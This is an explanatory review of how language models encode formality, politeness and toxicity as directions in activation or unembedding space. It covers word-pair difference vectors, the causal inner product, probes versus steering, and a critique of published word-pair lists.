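# How language models represent politeness, formality and toxicity: evidence from word pairs

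## What are formality, politeness and toxicity, and where could a model store them?

Formality, politeness and toxicity are social qualities of language. They concern how a speaker relates to a listener more than what the speaker says about the world. For example, "Could you assist me?" and "Gimme a hand" ask for the same thing, but the first is more formal and polite. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn these differences from their training text, and researchers want to know how the models represent them internally. One method uses word pairs, which are two words or short phrases that differ in one quality, such as *assist* and *help* for formality or *idiot* and *friend* for toxicity. The researcher runs both through the model and compares the numbers the model uses to encode them.

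There is a fair amount of published work of this kind on formality, but little on politeness and toxicity. The three qualities also overlap in ordinary speech, so a result that seems to be about one can easily be about another.

### Formality

Linguists call the variety of language that fits a situation a register. Formality is one aspect of register, and describes how far the wording suits official or distant relations rather than casual ones. In *Inducing Lexical Style Properties for Paraphrase and Genre Differentiation*, Pavlick and Nenkova (2015) gave a working definition that later word-pair research borrowed, in which formal language is how one talks to a superior and casual language is how one talks to friends.

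This definition is loose, but people can apply it. Pavlick and Nenkova asked crowd workers to rate 1,000 words and phrases on a sliding scale from casual to formal, with seven workers rating each. A worker's ratings correlated at about 0.65 with the average of the others' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly everyone put *proceedings* at the formal end and *all that stuff* at the casual end. The correlation fell to about 0.5 for whole sentences, apparently because the topic also influenced raters. For instance, they disagreed about sentences that discuss family life in formal words.

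Formality is closely related to complexity, which Pavlick and Nenkova define as the language of academics and experts, as opposed to the language used with children or non-native speakers. Human ratings of formality and complexity correlated at 0.7 across 900 sentences, although some sentences are formal and simple, such as "i want to thank you for listening tonight". *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* (2023) adopts both definitions. It labels *dad* and *father* as a formality pair and *help* and *assist* as a complexity pair, though either label seems defensible for the second pair.

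### Politeness

Most accounts of politeness are either based on *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) or critical of it. The book draws on English, on the Tamil of south India and on Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Its central idea is *face*, roughly a person's public self-image, which Brown and Levinson took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Negative face is the want to act without interference from others ("negative" is not a criticism here). Positive face is the want for others to approve of what one wants and is. Many everyday acts threaten face, and politeness is what speakers do to soften those threats. For example, a request threatens the hearer's negative face, a criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and an apology damages the speaker's own face.

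eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a teaching page, works through the case of someone at a bus stop who has no money for the fare. Three ways of asking are:

- "Give me some money!" This makes the request baldly, with nothing to soften it.
- "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." This appeals to friendship and so tends to the hearer's positive face.
- "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" This apologises for the intrusion and leaves room to refuse, which protects negative face.

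(The speaker could also just mention having forgotten to go to the bank, and hope.)

The appeal to a pal and the apology are both polite, yet one is casual and the other fairly formal. Brown and Levinson's notion of politeness deliberately covers both polite friendliness and polite formality. This makes it hard to choose word pairs. A list that contrasts deferential phrases with blunt ones will partly measure formality, and a list that mixes deferential phrases with chummy ones may not measure any clearly identifiable trait. Models also handle the two kinds of politeness unevenly. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) write feedback on someone's performance. The models relied on hedging and indirectness even where people preferred warmth.

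Linguists have heavily criticized the face account. Chen's *Chinese Politeness* lists five rival theories. In one, Hill and colleagues (1986) argue that politeness depends mainly on the speaker's choice in American English, but mainly on discerning what the situation requires in Japanese. If so, Japanese politeness is closer to formality than English politeness is, and a finding from English word pairs may not apply to Japanese.

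### Rudeness

Rudeness, which linguists also call impoliteness, is more than a lack of politeness. In an example from Chen, a drowning man who shouts "Help!" makes no effort to be polite but offends nobody. *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness* (Culpeper, 1996) therefore gives rudeness its own framework, which parallels Brown and Levinson's framework for politeness but describes strategies for attacking the other person and causing disharmony. The paper also discusses mock impoliteness, such as the insults that close friends trade without feeling attacked.

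On a Lancaster University page, Culpeper defines impoliteness as a negative attitude towards specific behaviours in specific contexts, sustained by people's expectations and beliefs about social organisation. By this definition, rudeness depends largely on how listeners judge the words, and a word list doesn't record those judgements.

### Toxicity

Formality, politeness and rudeness are concepts from linguistics, while toxicity is a label that engineers made for comment moderation. News sites were closing their comment sections because sorting abuse by hand cost too much. In 2017 Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw offered them the Perspective API, a service that other programs can call to score comments automatically. A site sends a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the number reflects how similar the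 comment is to comments that people had called toxic.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ..." and much of the research field adopted this definition. Jigsaw's service scores other attributes separately, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Toxicity in this sense is broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity.

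Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found trouble at several levels:

- The published definition requires two things, rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the instructions to the human raters accepted either one alone. The scorer therefore learned a broader quality than the one Jigsaw describes.
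- Toxic talk does not reliably make people leave. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there.
- The score does not measure severity. A comment at 0.8 is not twice as bad as one at 0.4.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The texts had not changed.

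As of early December 2026, the service still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February. From January, nobody will be able to score new texts with the tool used for many published toxicity results. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets, so researchers can still study those scores.

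### How the qualities come apart

Most readers of English would probably sort these four invented sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Formality | Politeness or rudeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sir, your stupidity is without equal." | formal | rude | toxic |
| "Bloody brilliant, you old bastard!" (to a friend) | casual | friendly | not toxic |
| "Applicants must submit the form by noon." | formal | neither | not toxic |
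| "Can you grab the door, pretty please?" | casual | polite | not toxic |

A scorer that sees only the text is likely to misjudge the first two. It may rate the friendly vulgarity as toxic because it contains a swear word and a term of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed for use among themselves. The scorer may also miss the formal insult because its wording is respectable. A study of American news, whose conclusion the AI Incident Database reprints, found Perspective misleading as a measure of incivility, partly because some sources express incivility through sarcasm.

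Even the labels in the table hold only for a particular speaker and hearer. In lecture notes at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the linguist Stephen Politzer-Ahles recalls a French teacher who showed displeasure at bad service by addressing a waiter with the familiar pronoun *tu*, which is ordinary between friends, instead of the expected *vous*. He also describes a Mandarin speaker who used the familiar "you" with her academic advisor but switched to the respectful one when she was about to disagree. Brown (1995), in *Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions*, argues that politeness depends on conveying a polite intention and is not inherent in any linguistic form.

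Judgements of toxicity also vary with the reader. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A model that reproduces a single toxicity score therefore reproduces an average over these differing judgements.

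### Where a model could store them

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into **tokens**, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The clerk was happy to assist." would probably become seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the full stop. A rarer word such as *condescendingly* would be split into several pieces. If a word in a word pair is split this way, the researcher has to decide which piece to examine or how to combine them.

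The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This starting list is the same for *assist* in every sentence. The lists then pass through a series of processing steps called **layers**. Each layer revises every token's list, partly by using information from other tokens. The list for a given token at a given layer is an **activation**. *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* examines BERT, an older model with 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. Including the starting list, each token has 13 or 25 activations, and a quality that is hard to find in one of them may be easy to find in another.

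By the later layers, the activation at *assist* can reflect *clerk* and *happy* as well as the verb itself. If the model encodes that this is a courteous exchange at a counter, it could store that information there. In models that write text from left to right, the activation at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the activation at *clerk* is identical in "The clerk was happy to assist" and "The clerk was an idiot". A researcher looking for the insult has to look at *idiot* or later. This restriction does not apply to BERT, which uses the words on both sides.

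A list of numbers can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers can then speak of a formality *direction*, along which the points for formal wording lie further out than the points for casual wording. They look for this direction by subtracting one side of a word pair from the other. The claim that models encode qualities as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

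Now stop the sentence early, at "The clerk was happy to". A model that writes text has to choose the next token, and it does so with the **unembedding**, a final table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the last activation, entry by entry, with the vector for *help* and adds up the products, which gives *help* a score. It does the same for *assist* and for every other token, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

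probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Only differences between scores matter in this formula. If *help* scores 6 and *assist* scores 4, then *help* is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If an ambassador's secretary replaces the clerk, the activation changes, so the gap might shrink or reverse, but the unembedding vectors stay the same. Formality could therefore show up in two places, in the fixed vectors as a property of the words *help* and *assist*, and in the activations as a property of the situation so far, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

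A single entry in an activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. A **sparse autoencoder** is one attempt to get around this. It is a second, separate network, which researchers train on large numbers of activations from the model under study. It learns a dictionary of features, each of them a direction, and rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few:

activation ≈ constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

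The dictionary may hold many thousands of features, but nearly all the weights for any one activation are zero, because training penalises the network for using many features at once as well as for rebuilding the activation badly. For the activation at *assist*, the features with non-zero weights might include one that is active on customer-service language and one that is active on formal verbs (both invented for illustration). A researcher using word pairs picks a quality and then looks for its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds the directions first and the researcher then names each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. The names are guesses, and sometimes poor ones, because a feature that is active on *idiot* could track insults, quarrels or just that word.

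## How does a list of word pairs become a direction inside a model?

To turn a list of word pairs into a formality direction, a researcher subtracts the casual word from the formal word in each pair and averages the results. The steps are:

1. Run every word through the model and record one vector for it, such as its activation at a chosen layer.
2. In each pair, subtract the casual word's vector from the formal word's vector.
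3. Average these differences over all the pairs. The average is the concept direction.
4. Score any new word by how far its vector extends along that direction.

Write h(word) for a word's vector. With n pairs, the direction v is

v = (1/n) × [ (h(formal₁) − h(casual₁)) + … + (h(formalₙ) − h(casualₙ)) ]

*Help* and *assist* both refer to giving aid, so subtracting one vector from the other should cancel any part that encodes this shared meaning. Averaging the differences across pairs then keeps what the pairs have in common and shrinks the quirks of single pairs, which point in many different directions. *CG-Probes* (2026) applies the same formula to patients' questions, pairing texts on the same topic so that the topic cancels.

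There are two common ways to score a new word. The dot product is the same multiply-and-add step with which a model scores possible next tokens. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

dot product = v · h(word)

cosine = v · h(word) ÷ (length of v × length of h(word))

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors, so a long vector has no advantage.

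Averaging the differences between paired words gives the same result as taking the difference between the two lists' averages. Matching *father* with *help* and *assist* with *dad* would therefore give exactly the same direction as matching *father* with *dad* and *assist* with *help*. Pairing still helps the researcher balance the two lists. But if the lists differ on average in some way other than formality, the direction will include that difference too.

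The method is simple enough to automate. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs of contrasting sentences for a concept such as formality, subtract the average vector of one side from that of the other, and score a target by its dot product with the resulting direction. The agent must also vary the grammar from pair to pair so that the direction does not depend on one type of sentence.

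### A worked example

Suppose a model had only three coordinates, which stood for topic, rarity and formality. (Real models have hundreds or thousands, and nobody labels them.) The pairs are *help*/*assist* and *dad*/*father*:

- *assist* − *help* = (2, 1, 2) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 2)
- *father* − *dad* = (−1, 0, 2) − (−1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 2)
- average = (0, 0.5, 2)

Topic has cancelled, as it should. Rarity has not, because *assist* is slightly rarer than *help* in this example and the other pair does nothing to offset that. The scores come out as follows:

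| Word | Topic | Rarity | Formality | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| assist | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| dad | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| father | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.87 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ocelot | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 |

*Ocelot* is no more formal than *cat*, yet by dot product it scores half as high as *father*. A neutral word with a rarity of 8 would score the same as *father*. Using the cosine reduces the problem here but doesn't remove it, and it also changes the order of the formal words. *Assist* scores higher than *father* by dot product but lower by cosine.

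Adding a pair in which the casual word is the rarer one would reduce the effect of rarity on the average. For example, a third pair with the difference (0, −1, 2) would bring the average to (0, 0, 2), and *ocelot* would score 0. If the formal word is usually the rarer one, the average will still include rarity however long the list is.

The same problem arises with whole sentences. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on refusal took the two sides of its comparison from separately collected datasets, so any other difference between the datasets could become part of the direction. The paper instead turns each query into a template with one slot and fills the slot with a phrase of the opposite kind, so the rest of the wording stays the same.

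### From word analogies to a gender direction

The method comes from older systems called word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013, researchers noticed that subtracting one word's vector from another's captured relationships between words. For example, *man* − *woman* was close to *king* − *queen*, so a program could solve "man is to king as woman is to …" by arithmetic.

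Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this method to study stereotypes in an embedding trained on Google News. They started from ten pairs, including *she*/*he* and *daughter*/*son*. The ten difference vectors were not parallel, partly because words have several senses. For example, *man* is also an exclamation and a verb, and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, can be a verb, as in *to grandfather a regulation*. So they took the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. It accounted for more than half of the variation.

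Some pairs indicated a word's gender more accurately than others. The researchers asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and checked whether each was closer to the female or the male word in a pair. This classified 93% of the words correctly with *herself*/*himself*, but only 75% with *Mary*/*John*.

The *she*/*he* direction also ranked occupations, with *homemaker* and *nurse* at one end and *maestro* and *skipper* at the other. This ranking correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are. *Nurse* is not female by definition, so the direction reflects how people used the words in the training text as well as what the words mean. A formality direction likely reflects both too.

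Word arithmetic is also less reliable than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used embedding, reportedly solved 75% of the items on one analogy test, but it solved under 30% on a larger test with more kinds of relationship.

### Counterfactual pairs and the unembedding

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to models that generate text and formalized it mathematically. They start from counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English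 to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot make both switches at once.

They subtract unembedding vectors, the fixed entries in the model's output table, instead of activations. Write u(word) for such a vector. Since only the difference between two tokens' scores affects how likely one is relative to the other:

log( probability of *assist* ÷ probability of *help* ) = activation · u(*assist*) − activation · u(*help*) = activation · ( u(*assist*) − u(*help*) )

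The difference vector between *assist* and *help* therefore determines how strongly a given context favours *assist*. If the difference vectors of all formality pairs point the same way and vary only in length, a single dot product between the activation and that shared direction shows whether the context favours the formal word in every pair. A direction made from isolated words could thus provide information about a whole situation.

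In practice, the differences point in only roughly the same direction. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Most were grammatical, such as verb endings, and none was formality, politeness or toxicity. For each pair, they computed the concept direction from the other pairs only and measured how far the left-out difference extended along it. They also measured this for 100,000 random word pairs. The left-out pairs aligned much better than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part (*bus*, *seats*).

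The directions also worked on running text, at least in the reported cases. A direction built from French and Spanish word pairs separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not.

### The causal inner product

The ordinary dot product between two unembedding vectors is partly arbitrary, because training constrains only the model's scores, and many different sets of vectors give the same scores. For example, stretching all the unembedding vectors along some axis and shrinking the activations along it to match can change the dot product but leaves every probability the same.

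If the vectors in the worked example are unembeddings, doubling the rarity coordinate changes the direction to (0, 1, 2) and *ocelot* to (3, 8, 0). *Ocelot*, a rare neutral word, now scores 8 while *father* still scores 4, so it has gone from half the score of *father* to twice that score. The model still produces exactly the same text.

Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with a *causal inner product*, which they design so that causally separable concepts come out perpendicular:

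causal inner product of a and b = aᵀ × Cov(u)⁻¹ × b

Here Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. It records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The justification for using it is the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any separable concept. For instance, learning that a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man.

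In the simplest case, where the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's contribution by its variance. Suppose the average word is the origin and the variances are 1 for topic, 4 for rarity and 1 for formality. *Father* still scores 4, but *ocelot* drops from 2 to (0.5 × 4) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Doubling the rarity coordinate raises its variance to 16, but *ocelot* still scores (1 × 8) ÷ 16 = 0.5, so the arbitrary choice of scale no longer matters. Rarity still has some effect on the score because it is part of the direction, and if it varied less than formality across the vocabulary, the correction would increase its influence relative to formality's.

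Something similar happened in the real model, LLaMA-2. One of the 27 concepts was the contrast between common and uncommon synonyms, such as *bad* and *terrible*. Its direction overlapped heavily with many concepts that should be separate from it under the ordinary dot product, but much less under the causal inner product. The ordinary product otherwise worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2. In Gemma-2B, a later model from Google, it failed to reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked.

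The same matrix converts an unembedding direction into one that a researcher can add to activations:

steering direction = Cov(u)⁻¹ × unembedding direction

Adding this vector changes the odds within any other pair in proportion to the causal inner product of the two concepts. If that product is zero, the odds within the other pair do not change. Park and colleagues tested the gender direction on the opening "Long live the". As they added more of it, *queen* became the most likely next word and *king* dropped out of the top five. Across 15 such openings, the odds of *King* against *king* did not change.

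Researchers disagree about how much the perpendicular directions prove. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that the covariance correction can make them more so. A near-zero product between the formality and gender directions, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two separately. A product that is still large after the correction is more informative.

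The assumption behind the formula is also less likely to hold for formality than for gender. Formal English words are probably rarer on average than casual ones, so formality and rarity would be correlated across the vocabulary even though either can vary without the other. Researchers still use the formula. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for instance, averages word-pair differences under it to compare languages.

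### Reading and steering need different directions

Averaging is one way to get a direction. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. Given activations h from texts that people have marked formal or casual, training finds a vector of weights w and an offset b such that

probability that the text is formal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A probe's weights also form a vector of the same size, so researchers often treat them as a direction. But a probe can use anything that helps it predict the label. Park and colleagues give the example that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on gender. The difference between the two members of a true counterfactual pair would not include that association.

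Steering uses a direction to change the model's text instead of classifying it. While the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation h with h + a × v, where v is the direction and a sets the strength. For a formality direction, a positive value of a should make the text more formal and a negative value more casual.

It is tempting to find the best probe and then steer with it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, checked whether that works for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They used answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 2,000 Yelp reviews. Between the mean difference and a direction that separates the two classes as cleanly as possible, they constructed a continuous range:

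direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the formula discounts coordinates that vary a lot among texts with the same label. A small λ discounts them heavily, which helps a probe. A very large λ removes the discount and leaves only the mean difference. The causal inner product also corrects for spread, but it measures spread across the vocabulary rather than across labelled texts. To make the steering comparison fair, the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

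The best direction for reading a concept was never the best for steering it, in any of the six combinations of model and concept:

- **Reading.** The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time. The mean difference managed 60–89%, where 50% is chance.
- **Steering truthfulness.** The best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction in the range clearly beat the mean difference.
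- **Steering sentiment.** The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27–56% stronger than the mean difference. When the researchers computed the directions from the same texts that they steered, this advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third.

Directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Probes, however, transferred better between models. After being mapped linearly from one model to another, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker call this only a tendency because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had fixed in advance. All 12 cases also come from the same three models, so they are not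 independent.

The study did not test formality, politeness or toxicity, and its directions come from whole texts rather than word pairs. Still, the result suggests that an accurate politeness probe may be a poor way to make a model polite, and that a word-pair direction that classifies texts badly may steer reasonably well.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a gap between difference vectors and probes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference vector is a step from one place in the space to another, whereas a probe is a rule for turning a place into a number. If the scale of a coordinate doubles, the step along it doubles too, but the probe's weight on it has to halve to give the same reading. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

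Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe vector to an activation as a type mismatch. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the next-token probabilities, then adds the probe and converts the result back. They tried both methods with a probe for third-person verbs on an unfinished sentence about costs to taxpayers, ending "to build and". Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as *to* along the way, while dual steering moved it from *maintain* to *maintains*.

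### Phrases and the single-token limit

The unembedding has one vector per token, so it has none for a phrase like "shut up". It has a vector for *shut* and probably one for *up*, but no vector for the whole phrase that could be subtracted from one for "be quiet". Averaging the vectors for *shut* and *up* would not help much, because the rudeness comes from the two words together.

Park and colleagues had to leave out even some single words, such as *princess*, because LLaMA-2 splits them into fragments (*prin* and *cess*). They could not fix the opposite problem, where a whole word is also a fragment of other words. The French word *est* is a single token, but that token also occurs in *estuary* and *estrogen*, so the same vector has to serve for all these words. The single-token limit is a minor problem for gender, which English marks with many short words, but a more serious one for politeness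 and rudeness, which people often express in phrases such as "would you mind" and "get lost".

To get around this, *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) keeps the output table and represents a longer word by several vectors at once. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) takes a more flexible approach and goes back to activations, using a method called SAND, short for "sum of activation-based normalized differences". Nguyen and Leng saw two problems with single-token pairs. The first is that some concepts have no such pairs. For example, "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token in it makes it false. The second is that a pair without context is ambiguous, since *king* and *queen* differ in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards.

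With SAND, the researcher runs the whole of "shut up" through the model and records the activation at its last token, which can reflect both words. Doing the same for "be quiet" and subtracting gives a difference dᵢ for that pair. SAND then scales every difference to length one before adding them up:

SAND direction ∝ d₁ ÷ length of d₁ + … + dₙ ÷ length of dₙ

The scaling gives each pair equal weight, so a single pair with a huge difference cannot dominate. Nguyen and Leng derive the formula by treating the scaled differences as noisy samples scattered around a true direction on a sphere. Under this noise model, the sum gives the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the direction that makes the observed differences most probable. In a second version, they measure length with the covariance matrix from the causal inner product.

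In their tests on truthfulness and on which of two scenarios is better for the people involved, both versions gave nearly the same direction as the plain average. The improvement they report is over principal components. On TruthfulQA, for example, SAND directions picked the true answer 62.3% of the time on average across three LLaMA-2 chat models, against 60.7% for principal components. When they steered with the gender and capitalisation pairs from the 2023 work, SAND shifted the odds the right way and the principal component shifted them the wrong way. (A principal component has no inherent sign, so some of that failure may be a matter of which end counts as positive.)

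SAND does little about unbalanced lists. In the worked example, the differences have lengths of about 2.24 and 2, so scaling them barely changes how much each contributes. When the result is rescaled so that *father* still scores 4, *ocelot* scores about 1.9 instead of 2. Using whole phrases may even make lists harder to balance, because "shut up" and "would you mind being quiet" differ in length and grammar as well as in politeness.

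### What a claim about a direction has to specify

By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025. Many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis rather than testing it. As usually stated, the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, because if the claim is only that models encode *some* qualities as directions, a quality without a direction is not a counterexample.

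They therefore ask that every claim name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Small changes in any of these can reverse a result. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers redefined the feature as "my piece or my opponent's", accuracy rose to 99% at one layer.

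The choice of layer matters especially for word pairs because the theorems about counterfactual pairs apply only to the last activation, which the model multiplies by the unembedding. Researchers tend to find the clearest directions in middle layers, however, and nobody has fully explained why. A researcher who finds a politeness direction in a middle layer cannot cite those theorems to support it.

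Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that papers often conflate. A claim about *formation* is that some linear function of the activation predicts the label, with an average error below a stated limit on the stated data. A claim about *use* is that the model relies on that information when it produces its output. Probes can support only a claim about formation. To support a claim about use, researchers have to change the activation and show that the output changes accordingly.

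The claim that language models represent formality as a direction is too vague to test. A testable version would be that a linear function of the activation at layer 8 of BERT-base ranks the more formal of two paraphrases higher in at least 90% of the pairs in a named dataset (the figures are invented). Even if true, this would show only that the activation contains information about formality, not that the model uses it. That may be enough for someone who wants to detect formal or toxic text, since a detector can use information that the model does not, but someone who wants to change what the model writes also needs evidence that the model uses the information.

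## Which word pairs have been used, and does each differ in one quality only?

A formality or toxicity direction depends heavily on the word pairs used to compute it. The lists below come from three papers. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made six lists about formality, politeness or toxicity, and they print one example from each. *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* uses seven formality pairs, and *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) uses five.

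| Contrast | Printed pairs | Pairs in the list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxic / neutral | *stupid* / *silly* | 50 | Liu and colleagues |
| toxic / polite | *idiot* / *friend* | 50 | Liu and colleagues |
| rude / polite | *shut up* / *please speak* | 50 | Liu and colleagues |
| polite / impolite | *sorry* / *shut-up* | 50 | Liu and colleagues |
| respectful / disrespectful | *sir* / *dude* | 50 | Liu and colleagues |
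| formal / informal | *assist* / *help* | 50 | Liu and colleagues |
| casual / formal | *my dad* / *father*, *yeah* / *yes*, *a whole bunch* / *full*, *ten years* / *decade*, *my gosh* / *jesus*, *first of all* / *foremost*, *breathing* / *respiratory* | 7 | *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* |
| casual / formal | *winner* / *recipient*, *terrible* / *disastrous*, *membership* / *affiliation*, *highest* / *paramount*, *test* / *verify* | 5 | Erk and Apidianaki |

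All the politeness and toxicity lists come from a single paper. To test its method more broadly, it adds 23 concepts to the 27 from Park and colleagues' 2023 work, which cover grammar, translation and simple meanings. The new concepts include sentiment, factuality and intensity, as well as the six above. The stated aim was for the words in each pair to differ only in the target quality and to match in part of speech, word structure and frequency. The paper's description of the lists gives no source for the words and mentions no check by human raters. According to the caption, every concept has 50 pairs, but the table gives 30 for some, such as the contrast between general and specific words (*animal*, *dog*).

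Both older lists come from Pavlick and Nenkova's work on paraphrases. The list of seven consists of examples from their paper. Seven is few, but earlier research on adjective intensity had found that a handful of pairs, or even one, worked almost as well as a whole corpus. Erk and Apidianaki used a dataset in which people had judged which of two paraphrases is more formal, and kept five pairs on which the raters agreed strongly. This is the most careful procedure of the three, but they call the way researchers generally choose such words ad hoc and warn that the choice, number and order of the pairs can strongly affect the direction.

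The same problem is well known in research on social bias. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, five picked words by hand, and only two used crowd workers. Some lists were themselves prejudiced. For example, one list for ugliness included *fat* and *chubby*.

The choice of list also changed the results. Antoniak and Mimno took several published lists of female words and measured how close each was to a direction for unpleasantness. The results were similar across lists in an embedding trained on reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in one trained on reviews of history books and biographies. A finding from one politeness list may likewise not hold for another.

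### Checking the printed examples

One way to check a pair is to swap the two words in a sentence and see what changes. In a true counterfactual pair, only the target quality would. The six examples from *Concept Component Analysis* do unevenly on this test:

- *Assist* and *help* do best. Either verb fits "The clerk was happy to …" and the meaning stays the same. But *help* is much more common, which conflicts with the aim of equal frequency, and it is also a noun and a cry for rescue.
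- *Stupid* and *silly* both criticise, and differ mainly in strength. A "silly question" is still a mild put-down, so this pair compares more toxic with less toxic rather than toxic with neutral.
- *Sir* and *dude* are both ways to address a man. However, *sir* is formal as well as respectful, while *dude* is casual and often friendly. The pair would fit a formality list at least as well.
- *Idiot* and *friend* differ in meaning as well as tone, since one insults a person's intelligence and the other names a relationship. *Friend* is a pleasant word but not an especially polite one.
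- *Sorry* and *shut-up* perform different acts. One apologises and the other gives an order, so in Brown and Levinson's terms they threaten different people's face.
- *Shut up* and *please speak* give opposite orders. A closer polite match for "shut up" would be "please be quiet". As it stands, the difference between the two phrases includes the difference between silence and speech.

One pair comes close to differing in manner only, two are debatable, and three differ in content as much as in manner. Each example is only one of the 50 pairs in its list, and the other 49 may be better. But people usually print examples that illustrate a concept well, so these are at least weak evidence that pairs in the politeness and rudeness lists tend to differ in more than manner.

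It may not be possible to find much better pairs of single words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even human annotators find it hard to construct good counterfactual pairs. English has many casual and formal words with nearly the same meaning, but an insult usually adds a claim, as "idiot" does when it replaces "person". If a word's toxicity lies partly in the claim it makes, no other word can keep the claim and lose all the toxicity.

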